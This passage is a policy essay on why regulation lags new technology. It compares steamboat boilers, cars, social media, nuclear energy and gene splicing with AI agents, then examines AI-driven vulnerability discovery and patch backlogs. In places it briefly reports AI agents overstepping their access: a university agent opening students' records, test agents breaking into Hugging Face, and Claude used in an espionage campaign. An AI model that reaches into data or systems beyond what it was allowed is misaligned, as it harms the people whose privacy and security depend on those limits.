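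Croy objects that flexibility costs money. Nobody can decide how much flexibility to pay for without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge held that such predictions are impossible early on. Croy more modestly advises making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct, which seems right for rules too.

Bennett Moses suggests making rules easier to correct by having the legislature set a broad goal and leave the details to an expert agency, which can usually update them faster. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts at the time she wrote also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency could settle many uncertainties itself. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, which probably makes this approach slower and less certain. The danger of lock-in is therefore a good argument against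 rules that are hard to amend, whenever they are passed, but a weaker one against acting early.

The last objection is to the metaphor of a race, which Bennett Moses points out treats law and technology as two objects whose progress someone could measure on the same track. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, goes further and calls law a social technology that can keep up and is often far ahead. Law also makes technologies possible. Governments subsidised railways, required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation, and wrote the traffic rules and technical standards that let people use new machines together. An agent that buys a plane ticket depends on contract law and the rules of the card networks.

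These are good reasons to drop the metaphor, but institutions may still correct serious harm too late. A legal system can do a lot to help agents spread and still be slow to detect problems.

### How much of the premise survives

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution and made flying extraordinarily safe. It finds that this experience clearly refutes an exceptionless version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which nobody could ever control a technology's harms. In its environmental cases, regulation usually lags and then catches up. Supporters of control often lose the first round or two, but as the technology spreads, its harms become harder to deny and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce them. Collingridge was right that growth also creates interests opposed to change.

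The article counts this catching up as success only if nature can withstand the delay without a collapse. It also finds that regulators have done better where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, for example, but chemists already understand its pollutants. Regulators have done worse where the cause of harm is new, where the risk depends on how people react, or where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and hard to define.

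AI agents pose both familiar and poorly defined risks. An unauthorised payment is a familiar loss even if an agent made it, and banks already have ways to trace and sometimes reverse it. An agent's ability to combine tools in ways its designers never listed is much closer to the diffuse, poorly defined capabilities that regulators have found hard to manage.

A moderate version of the second premise therefore holds. New binding rules written for a technology will usually come after people are already using it widely, because the rules require evidence, agreement and review, and agreement and review are slow partly by design. This doesn't apply to a regulator that already has the powers it needs, or to a payment network that can change its own terms. Both may act within days once they can see the harm. The premise is strongest for harms that are hard to see, spread quickly and can't be undone,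 because a rule made afterwards can at best prevent the next case.

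## What steamboats, cars, nuclear energy, gene splicing and social media show

If institutions adapt slowly for lasting reasons, they should have adapted slowly to earlier technologies too. American steamboat boilers, motor cars and social media are the usual examples of late regulation. Nuclear energy and recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing genetic material from different organisms, are the usual examples of early regulation. The table gives the same facts for each. Several of the dates are judgments, especially the date when people knew of serious harm.

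| Technology | Wide use | Serious harm known | First binding rule | First rule that worked | Toll in between | What ended the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1820s | 1816 | 1838 | 1852 | 3,270 deaths by 1848 | Disasters, better knowledge, some owners' support |
| Cars (US) | After 1908 | 1910s | 1966 (federal) | 1966, helped by seat-belt laws from 1984 | About 1.54 million deaths | Senate hearings and a corporate scandal |
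| Social media | After 2006 | About 2016–18 | 2017 (Germany), 2022 (EU) | Not yet clear | No agreed count | Political scandals |
| Nuclear energy | 1945 (weapons), late 1950s (power) | 1945 | 1946 (US) | 1946 at home, 1970 abroad in part | Over 100,000 deaths, all before the first rule | The bombing of Japan |
| Recombinant DNA | Late 1970s | Feared from 1971, never observed | 1976 (US) | 1976, though nobody can test it | None known | The scientists' own alarm |

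### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came less than a decade later, near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Most explosions happened at or near docks because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fires burning to save time, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. By 1838, explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, as *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* notes.

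*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the early debates in Congress as reactions to spectacular accidents. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House considered an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill did not pass. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress again passed no rule, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, which may have been the first federal grant for scientific research. The researchers worked from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that boilers burst because the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded.

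In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. By July the U.S. Congress had passed the country's first federal safety regulation. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. But an inspector came only when the owner called him and paid his five-dollar fee. He had to certify that in his opinion the boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the Act set no test for him to apply. Langlois and colleagues report that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a careful look at a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure test. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

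In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed much stricter rules for passenger steamboats. Customs officers could not issue a boat's papers until they had evidence that it met every requirement. Inspectors chosen by public officials now had to test each boiler once a year with pressurized water. A standard new boiler, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch and had to withstand 165 in the test. Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, so that engineers could not hold it shut to gain speed. The government now paid for the inspections, and its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots.

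Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year and compared explosions per mile before and after each law. They found no effect from the 1838 Act, but found that explosions per mile averaged about 63% below the earlier trend in the eight years after the 1852 Act. A new kind of pump that kept working at the dock spread just before 1852 and may have contributed. However, the effect disappeared when the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, which is decent evidence that the law mattered.

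A supporter of the law claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the seven months since it took effect. The estimates for the western rivers imply that deaths from explosions fell from 238 in 1852 to ten in 1853, then rose to 114 in 1854. The law also left other dangers largely in place. In 1860, explosions caused only 80 of the 474 steamboat deaths counted in Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*.

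Under the weak law, steamboat explosions killed about 1,560 people on the western rivers alone from 1839 to 1852. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes the long delay in effective regulation to opposition from owners, disagreement about what caused explosions and, most seriously, doubts about whether Congress had the constitutional power to interfere. Knowledge about the causes also spread slowly. The Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and confusion persisted until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

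By 1852, western owners wanted a new system too, partly so that the government would pay for it. Another run of disasters made the matter urgent. *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law passed. That death toll is hard to reconcile with the figure of 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so it may include other waters or other kinds of accident.

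### Motor cars

Henry Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 751 road deaths in the United States in 1908, more than 10,000 in 1918 and more than 30,000 in 1930. States and cities set speed limits and licensed drivers, but Congress did not authorise general safety standards for car design until 1966. From 1908 to 1966, about 1.54 million people died on American roads. No law could have prevented all of those deaths, so the figure is an upper limit on the number due to the delay.

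People knew that cars were deadly but disagreed about why. Weingroff (2021) explains in *A Moment in Time* that safety campaigns, with the car industry's support, had focused on roads and drivers rather than the cars themselves. Ford introduced a car with many safety features in 1956, but it sold poorly, and manufacturers concluded that safety was bad for business. In April 1959, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an official in the Labor Department, and the lawyer Ralph Nader each published an article arguing that the industry could already build much safer cars. Congress did not act for another six years.

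In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a bill that would authorise federal car safety standards within six years. His administration expected Congress to resist the idea, but Senator Abraham Ribicoff thought the timetable was too slow. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), he asked whether they were going to watch 50 million new cars leave the factories without any safety regulation. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. General Motors had already hired private detectives to look for ways to discredit him, and in February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate building. Ribicoff's chief counsel told Nader that the incident would get a strong bill passed. In March, a General Motors executive apologised to Nader at a televised hearing.

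The car safety bill then passed the Senate by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 317 to 0. Johnson signed the final version on September 9, 1966. Congress had left the design of cars to their makers for decades, but it reversed itself less than 18 months after Ribicoff's first hearing.

It is harder to say how well the law worked. The death rates are:

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
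| --- | --- | --- |
| 1908 | 751 | 40.59 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1982 | 43,945 | 2.76 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rate fell by a factor of 7.4 in the 58 years before the 1966 federal law and by a factor of 4.6 in the 58 years after it. The early rate was extremely high, and basic improvements to roads, cars and driving probably brought it down quickly, so the 16 years on either side of the law are a fairer comparison. The rate fell 24% from 1950 to 1966, despite rising after 1961, and fell 50% from 1966 to 1982.

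*Motor-Vehicle Safety*, from the US public health agency CDC, credits changes that followed the 1966 laws, such as energy-absorbing steering wheels, shatter-resistant windscreens and better barriers between lanes. It also shows that requiring equipment can leave much of the problem unsolved. New cars had seat belts, but only about 11% of people wore them in 1981. The first state law requiring people to wear them came in 1984, and by 1997 use had reached 68%.

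Britain made the opposite mistake with cars. Parliament's Locomotives Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam traction engines, which frightened horses and could weigh up to 14 tons. An amendment in 1878 dropped the flag but kept the walker and the speed limits, so when light petrol cars arrived, the law was, in Bennett Moses's terms, poorly targeted. Parliament finally exempted vehicles under three tons in 1896, after the new car industry had lobbied for about a year. The Act is good evidence that early rules can lock in a mistake, but it also suggests that legislators correct such mistakes faster when an organised industry is losing money from them.

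### Social media

The United States also made an early rule for social media, but this one protected companies from liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in February 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was thinking of bulletin boards and early online services. Facebook began in 2004, opened to the general public in 2006 and had a billion users by 2012. The law therefore settled much of the question of responsibility before algorithms ranked news feeds for a billion people.

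Many governments became concerned about serious harm from social media only after about 2016, when Russian operatives used it to interfere in the American presidential election. In 2018, United Nations investigators said Facebook was useful to people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had driven out some 700,000 Rohingya the year before. Germany passed a law in 2017 that required large networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and to accept outside audits, and it took full effect in February 2024.

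Social media's harms have no agreed count to compare with steamboat and road deaths. A coroner can tell whether a boiler killed someone, but researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health or how many votes a campaign of false posts changes. The companies hold much of the data researchers would need. For the same reason, nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the Digital Services Act works. Of the five technologies, social media fits the Collingridge dilemma best, because billions of people and a large advertising industry depended on it by the time its harms were clear.

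### Nuclear energy

Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and a secret American project built the first reactor in 1942. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. Less than a year later, on August 1, 1946, President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The act created a civilian commission, gave the government ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it, and imposed strict secrecy. Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954, and the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened in 1957. The United States therefore had a binding domestic law about a decade before commercial use began.

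The international record is worse. Despite American secrecy, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, a quarter of a century after Hiroshima. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. How much of that restraint came from the treaty, and how much from alliances and cost, is disputed.

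The nuclear case is also unusual because the state developed and used the technology before regulating it. There was no established industry to resist the 1946 Act. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral considers nuclear weapons a counterproductive analogy for AI and prefers the Human Genome Project, in which public funding directed a new technology towards public benefit. That is a reasonable objection to using the bomb as a general model, but the case still shows that a state can control a technology quickly when it owns the essential material.

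### Recombinant DNA

Biologists began to worry about gene splicing before anyone could do it routinely. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg described his plan to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about 80 people then argued over the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how, after a conference in 1973, the participants decided to take their concerns to the public.

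In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance to drugs that their species did not already resist. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent gene splicing, also signed. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and drew up safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

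Nobody had been hurt by gene splicing when scientists voluntarily paused some of their experiments. *Trust in Science* explains that they feared infectious DNA whose biological properties they could not fully predict. The guidelines therefore required stricter containment for experiments guessed to be more dangerous, with special laboratories for the riskier ones. No serious accident followed, and the NIH began to relax the rules in 1978. This doesn't show whether the precautions worked or the danger had been small all along. Either way, they held up research only modestly, since the pause lasted about seven months and researchers could do most of the postponed work under the new rules.

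The guidelines also did not bind companies that used their own money, though many chose to follow them. The biologists acted early on laboratory safety, which they were equipped to handle, but the guidelines left open whether people should move genes between species at all, or whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of humans.

### What made regulation early or late

The institutions in the late cases were not always slow once they had recognised the problem. Congress regulated cars less than 18 months after Ribicoff's first hearing. The Digital Services Act came about six years after the 2016 election, while the NIH guidelines came five years after the conversation over beer in Sicily. The main difference is how far the technology had spread when people recognised the problem. Biologists raised the alarm when perhaps a few dozen laboratories could splice genes, whereas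 social media already had billions of users when governments turned to it.

Liu divides governance lag into time to observe, interpret and respond. Steamboat explosions and car crashes were easy to observe, but people misread the causes for decades, blaming hydrogen in the boilers for the explosions and bad drivers for most road deaths. The response to steamboat explosions was also slow, because of the constitutional doubts and because Congress first passed a law that didn't work. The second premise places most of the lasting delay in the response stage, but these histories suggest that interpretation can cause as much delay or more. This weakens the premise somewhat, since research can shorten interpretation. The Franklin Institute did so with a few years of experiments, although the government then failed to get the results to the people who ran the boats.

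Visible disasters prompt regulation, but less reliably than people tend to think. The historian Louis Hunter, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, wrote that legislators responded to "the shock of individual disasters" more than to total losses. That explains why steamboats got a federal law after about 2,000 deaths, while cars, which usually killed one or two people at a time, didn't get one until more than a million people had died. But the steamboat disasters of 1824 and 1830 led to no regulation, and the one in 1838 led to a bad law. Recombinant DNA got rules without a disaster. A shock seems to work best when someone already has a workable remedy, as inspectors did in 1852 and car engineers did in 1966.

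When an industry has few producers, rules are easier to enforce, but the producers have more power to prevent them. Reactors were easy to regulate when the government owned them all, and steamboats were harder because hundreds of small partnerships owned them. Yet a handful of companies made nearly all American cars, and for decades they used their influence to keep attention on drivers. Concentration probably helps most after the political fight is over, as with the 1966 law, which could change millions of cars by changing what a few factories built.

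Scarce materials largely explain why nuclear energy could be controlled, but not why gene splicing could. Enriched uranium and plutonium require huge plants that are difficult to hide, whereas a biologist could splice genes with ordinary bacteria and some purified enzymes. Gene splicing was controlled through professional consensus, backed by public funding. The few people who understood the technique knew one another, so they could agree on a pause, and most depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce what they agreed. Engineers and boat owners had no comparable agreement about boilers before 1849, and Nader complained that the car industry had largely paid for the consensus on road safety.

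Insurers can make a safety regime work better, but they did not start one for steamboats or cars. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which combined inspections with cover, opened in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, according to Design World. That was half a century after the first deadly steamboat explosion and 14 years after the effective law. Weingroff reports Nader's charge that car insurers had known about unsafe designs for years and accepted confidential payments from manufacturers for claims.

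The clearest common feature of the rules that worked is that officials could withhold something. A customs officer could refuse a steamboat its papers. The government could keep unsafe new cars off the market, deny a company uranium or cut off a laboratory's grant. This power is only as effective as the test for approval. The 1838 steamboat Act also required a certificate for a licence, but owners could get one from an inspector who depended on their fees.

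### Which of these conditions hold for agents

AI agents could cause disasters as visible as the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself across the early internet, or the flash crash of 2010, but many failures leave no sign that outsiders can see. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university's AI agent that answered questions about the academic calendar. The agent had started to open students' personal records, which it didn't need. Engineers found this in the access logs and fixed it, but nobody made an official record because no rule required one. A steamboat boiler that nearly burst might also have gone unrecorded. But people on the dock would have noticed an explosion, while an agent may copy private files and leave everything looking normal.

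August points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have covered the university, because it applies only to high-risk systems and leaves out near misses. She also writes that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned this summer that the company's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. August audits AI systems for a living, so she stands to gain from more audits, but she is right that insurers and regulators can't learn much from failures that nobody records. For agents, the delay may begin at the observation stage, which was the easiest stage for steamboats and cars.

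The most hopeful similarity with the early cases is that only a few companies make the strongest models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, restrict it or add a safeguard for every customer within hours, which no car maker could do to cars already on the road. OpenAI's shutdown of its training service in July shows that a developer can act this quickly when it wants to. But these companies also have money and political influence, as the car makers did, and may prefer rules that leave their products alone.

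Developers also lose control of models they don't keep to themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and nobody can recall the copies. Governments have some control over who trains the largest models, because powerful chips are scarce and expensive, but running a finished model takes much less computing power. Access to the necessary materials is therefore a possible point of control during training, as it is with enriched uranium, but much less so afterwards, as with gene splicing. Gene splicing was still manageable because its users were a small community that relied on grants, which is not true of the people who use agents.

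AI experts agree less than the biologists at Asilomar did. They disagree about whether the main problem is loss of control, misuse or ordinary commercial harm, and each would call for a different rule. Most of the leading developers are competing companies, so a firm that paused alone would fall behind. Berg's colleagues competed too, but mostly for credit, and few of them stood to lose much money from a delay of several months. Governments don't own the leading models, but they buy AI systems and fund some research. They could attach conditions to that money, as the NIH did, though it makes up a smaller share of total funding than the NIH's money did.

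Each of these controls is weaker when a technology crosses borders. In 1837, after the steamer *Home* sank and 95 of its passengers died, Charleston ordered steamboat inspections. A city could do little about boats that moved constantly between jurisdictions, but Congress eventually could. AI agents move between countries in the same way, and no legislature has authority over all countries. The closest precedent among the five cases is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took more than two decades to establish and could rely on inspections of a scarce material.

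None of these technologies is a good precedent for the speed of AI agents. A burst boiler harmed only the people near it, so Congress could respond to one disaster before the next. A flaw in a widely used agent may affect every copy within minutes. Boilers also changed slowly. According to Langlois and colleagues, the typical western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so a law in 1852 could specify the pressure for a boiler of a given width and thickness and still make sense years later. An equally exact rule for agents could be out of date before it took effect.

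### What five cases cannot prove

These five cases cannot show how often regulation is late, because they are not typical. People remember late regulation because the toll was high, and they remember Asilomar because scientists rarely ask for limits on their own work. Many other technologies caused small problems that existing law or ordinary engineering fixed without much dispute, and few people write histories of them. Institutions would look faster if the list included the electric can opener, and slower if it included asbestos and leaded petrol.

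Judging a technology in hindsight also requires choosing how to measure harm. From 1825 to 1851, deaths from steamboat explosions on the western rivers rose from about 30 a year to 150, but travel grew about 36-fold, so the risk per mile fell by 86%. Someone in 1851 could truthfully have said that steamboats were a growing menace or that they were steadily becoming safer. Langlois and colleagues also find that deaths per mile from boiler explosions were of the same order as deaths per mile in cars for most of the twentieth century, though the two measures are not fully comparable. Similarly, the American road death rate has fallen 78% since 1966, but the number of deaths has fallen only 23%. Whether a law seems to have come too late, or to have worked, depends on whether one thinks the total number of deaths or the death rate matters more.

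The comparison of causes is weaker still. It considers six possible causes but has only five cases, so several explanations will fit all five cases. State ownership and scarce materials occur together in the nuclear case, and nothing in the other four separates their effects. Four of the cases are also mainly American, and the doubts about federal power that delayed the steamboat law would have mattered little in many other countries. A better test would follow every technology on a list drawn up when they were new, before anyone knew which would do serious harm.

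## Agents in cybersecurity and the time it takes to repair software

The third premise of the pessimistic case is that, while institutions catch up, harm or dependence develops that is hard to undo. Cybersecurity has the best evidence on harm, because attackers already use AI agents and several organisations count the flaws that agents find and the repairs that follow. It also has an early example of institutions responding quickly to self-spreading software.

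On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm on the internet. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, which slowed infected computers until they were useless. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network, though that figure began as a rough guess. Programmers at several universities worked through the night and had repairs circulating within about a day. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency had founded the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to take reports of such problems and coordinate repairs. In 1990, a jury convicted Morris under an existing computer fraud law, passed in 1986.

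The Morris worm shows that institutions can respond quickly, but it was a fairly easy case. Administrators noticed it within hours, many of them knew one another, and the worm destroyed no files, so a repaired machine worked as well as before. The system that developed afterwards still depends on people reporting flaws to other people, who repair them.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

A flaw usually goes through five steps:

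1. *Finding.* A researcher or an AI model notices a possible flaw.
2. *Checking.* Someone reproduces it, decides whether it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. *Reporting.* The finder privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the software.
4. *Repairing.* The maintainers design, test and release a patch.
5. *Installing.* Everyone who runs the software updates their own copy.

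By convention, those who find a software vulnerability publish its details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline pushes maintainers to fix the flaw and gives users time to update, but publication also informs attackers.

AI has mainly sped up the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that serious flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Models can draft patches too, but a maintainer still has to check that a patch doesn't break something else. Installing patches takes even longer in places such as hospitals, which can't restart important machines whenever they like.

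### How a backlog grows

The arithmetic is simple:

backlog = starting backlog + (reports per month − repairs per month) × months

Suppose a project receives ten valid reports a month and repairs ten, so it has no backlog. Then AI raises the number of reports to 100 a month. Several of Anthropic's partners described an increase of this size in their own bug-finding. If the maintainers double their repairs to 20 a month, the backlog still grows by 80 a month and reaches 960 after a year. Clearing it would take another four years even if no new reports arrived.

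The formula overstates the danger because it treats all flaws alike. If only ten of the 100 monthly reports are serious, the maintainers can repair those immediately and leave the trivial ones. But they first have to identify the serious ones, so a backlog in checking reports can be as harmful as a backlog in repairs.

### The flaws that Claude found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but decided not to release it to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated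 tests had run five million times. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. No law required Anthropic to withhold the model from the public or to give these organisations access, although a US export directive later cut off access to the model's successor for a time.

At a congressional hearing on June 4, Jack Cable, whose company secures AI-written code, testified that of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos, "only 6% of them have been fixed" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His figure came from Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws as of May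 22.

Cable quoted the figure correctly, but it somewhat overstates the problem. Many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic had also sent 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request, and some of those were probably wrong. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 flaws rated high or critical.

Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard, and the newer numbers are a better test:

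| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports that had been patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. At that pace of patching, the existing backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic stopped reporting.

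Recent reports account for only some of the unpatched flaws. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months, well past the usual 90 days. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for later reports, but Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, which would make it higher.

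A second backlog forms before the reports go out. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates. Anthropic acknowledges that it is also holding back many confirmed flaws for lack of capacity, and calls human review "the rate limiting step".

Critics see Glasswing as a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), this is the number of individual findings that Anthropic's records mark as "fixed", while the higher count of 629 fixes includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. The higher count is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic's findings for attention.

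VulnCheck makes a stronger point about the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, which a huge number of programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. According to Cornelißen, curl's lead developer spent hours in May on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings and found only one minor flaw. If many reports are like these, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, but it wastes the time of the people who make the real repairs.

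Outsiders know much less about commercial software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found by Glasswing partners from April to July, but not how many were repaired. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing details. There is good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but publishing the number of repairs would reveal little to attackers.

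### Harm so far

VulnCheck traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. This is some evidence against the third premise, though it covers only public flaws and attacks that somebody noticed. VulnCheck also thinks the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates reflect other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, in which case attackers could find them too.

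The best-known case of harm from an AI agent's intrusions began with people misusing a model and did not involve the backlog. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, says this compressed months of skilled work into a few days.

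The estimate describes how much of the work the attackers automated. People still chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each operation. They also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included exaggerated or invented findings. The estimate comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little for them to verify it. Even if the true share was closer to half, a small team could have attacked many more organisations than it could by hand.

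Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims. That is very fast compared with legislation, but no response can undo the theft of a document. The campaign therefore supports the third premise, on a small scale. It also suggests that the time to repair software is only part of the problem, since intruders can take data much faster than any maintainer can write a patch.

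In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) told the June hearing about a 2026 case in which criminals used AI to develop an attack on a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to those who could repair it. Google's threat intelligence group, which she leads, discovered the attack, and Google and the software's maker had the flaw patched before the criminals could exploit it on a mass scale as planned. This was the only such case Google had confirmed, though Joyce expected that other attacks of this kind were already in use. She was also worried about attackers using flaws soon after publication, before users install the patch.

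### What the newest models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most informative public tests of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full intrusion requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the intrusion, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

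Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the model struggled against a hardened, actively defended network, but AISI's published results don't show this. Its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The lack of defenders is a reason to doubt that the results apply to a large bank, but less so for a small clinic, whose network may well resemble the simulation.

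The limits AISI found held for about a month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the company simulation three times. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of security tasks models could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its earlier estimate of eight months. Both models exceeded even the faster trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

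Later models have continued the trend. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 come close to completing the whole company simulation on a typical attempt. AISI's simulations still lacked active defenders, but in July OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

Restricted release gives defenders a head start only until other developers catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on the company simulation. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, comparable open models would have been due around November, when maintainers had patched 12% of the reported open-source flaws. This estimate is rough at best, because AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open models will match the recent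 jump. Still, a seven-month head start would be far too short at the current rate of repair.

Anthropic has meanwhile widened access. Since October, approved security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels, each with different safeguards. In a test of 50 tasks reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the basic defensive level and none for teams approved to simulate attacks. This control is quick and flexible, but it applies only to people who use Anthropic's models.

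### European rules and behaviour in use

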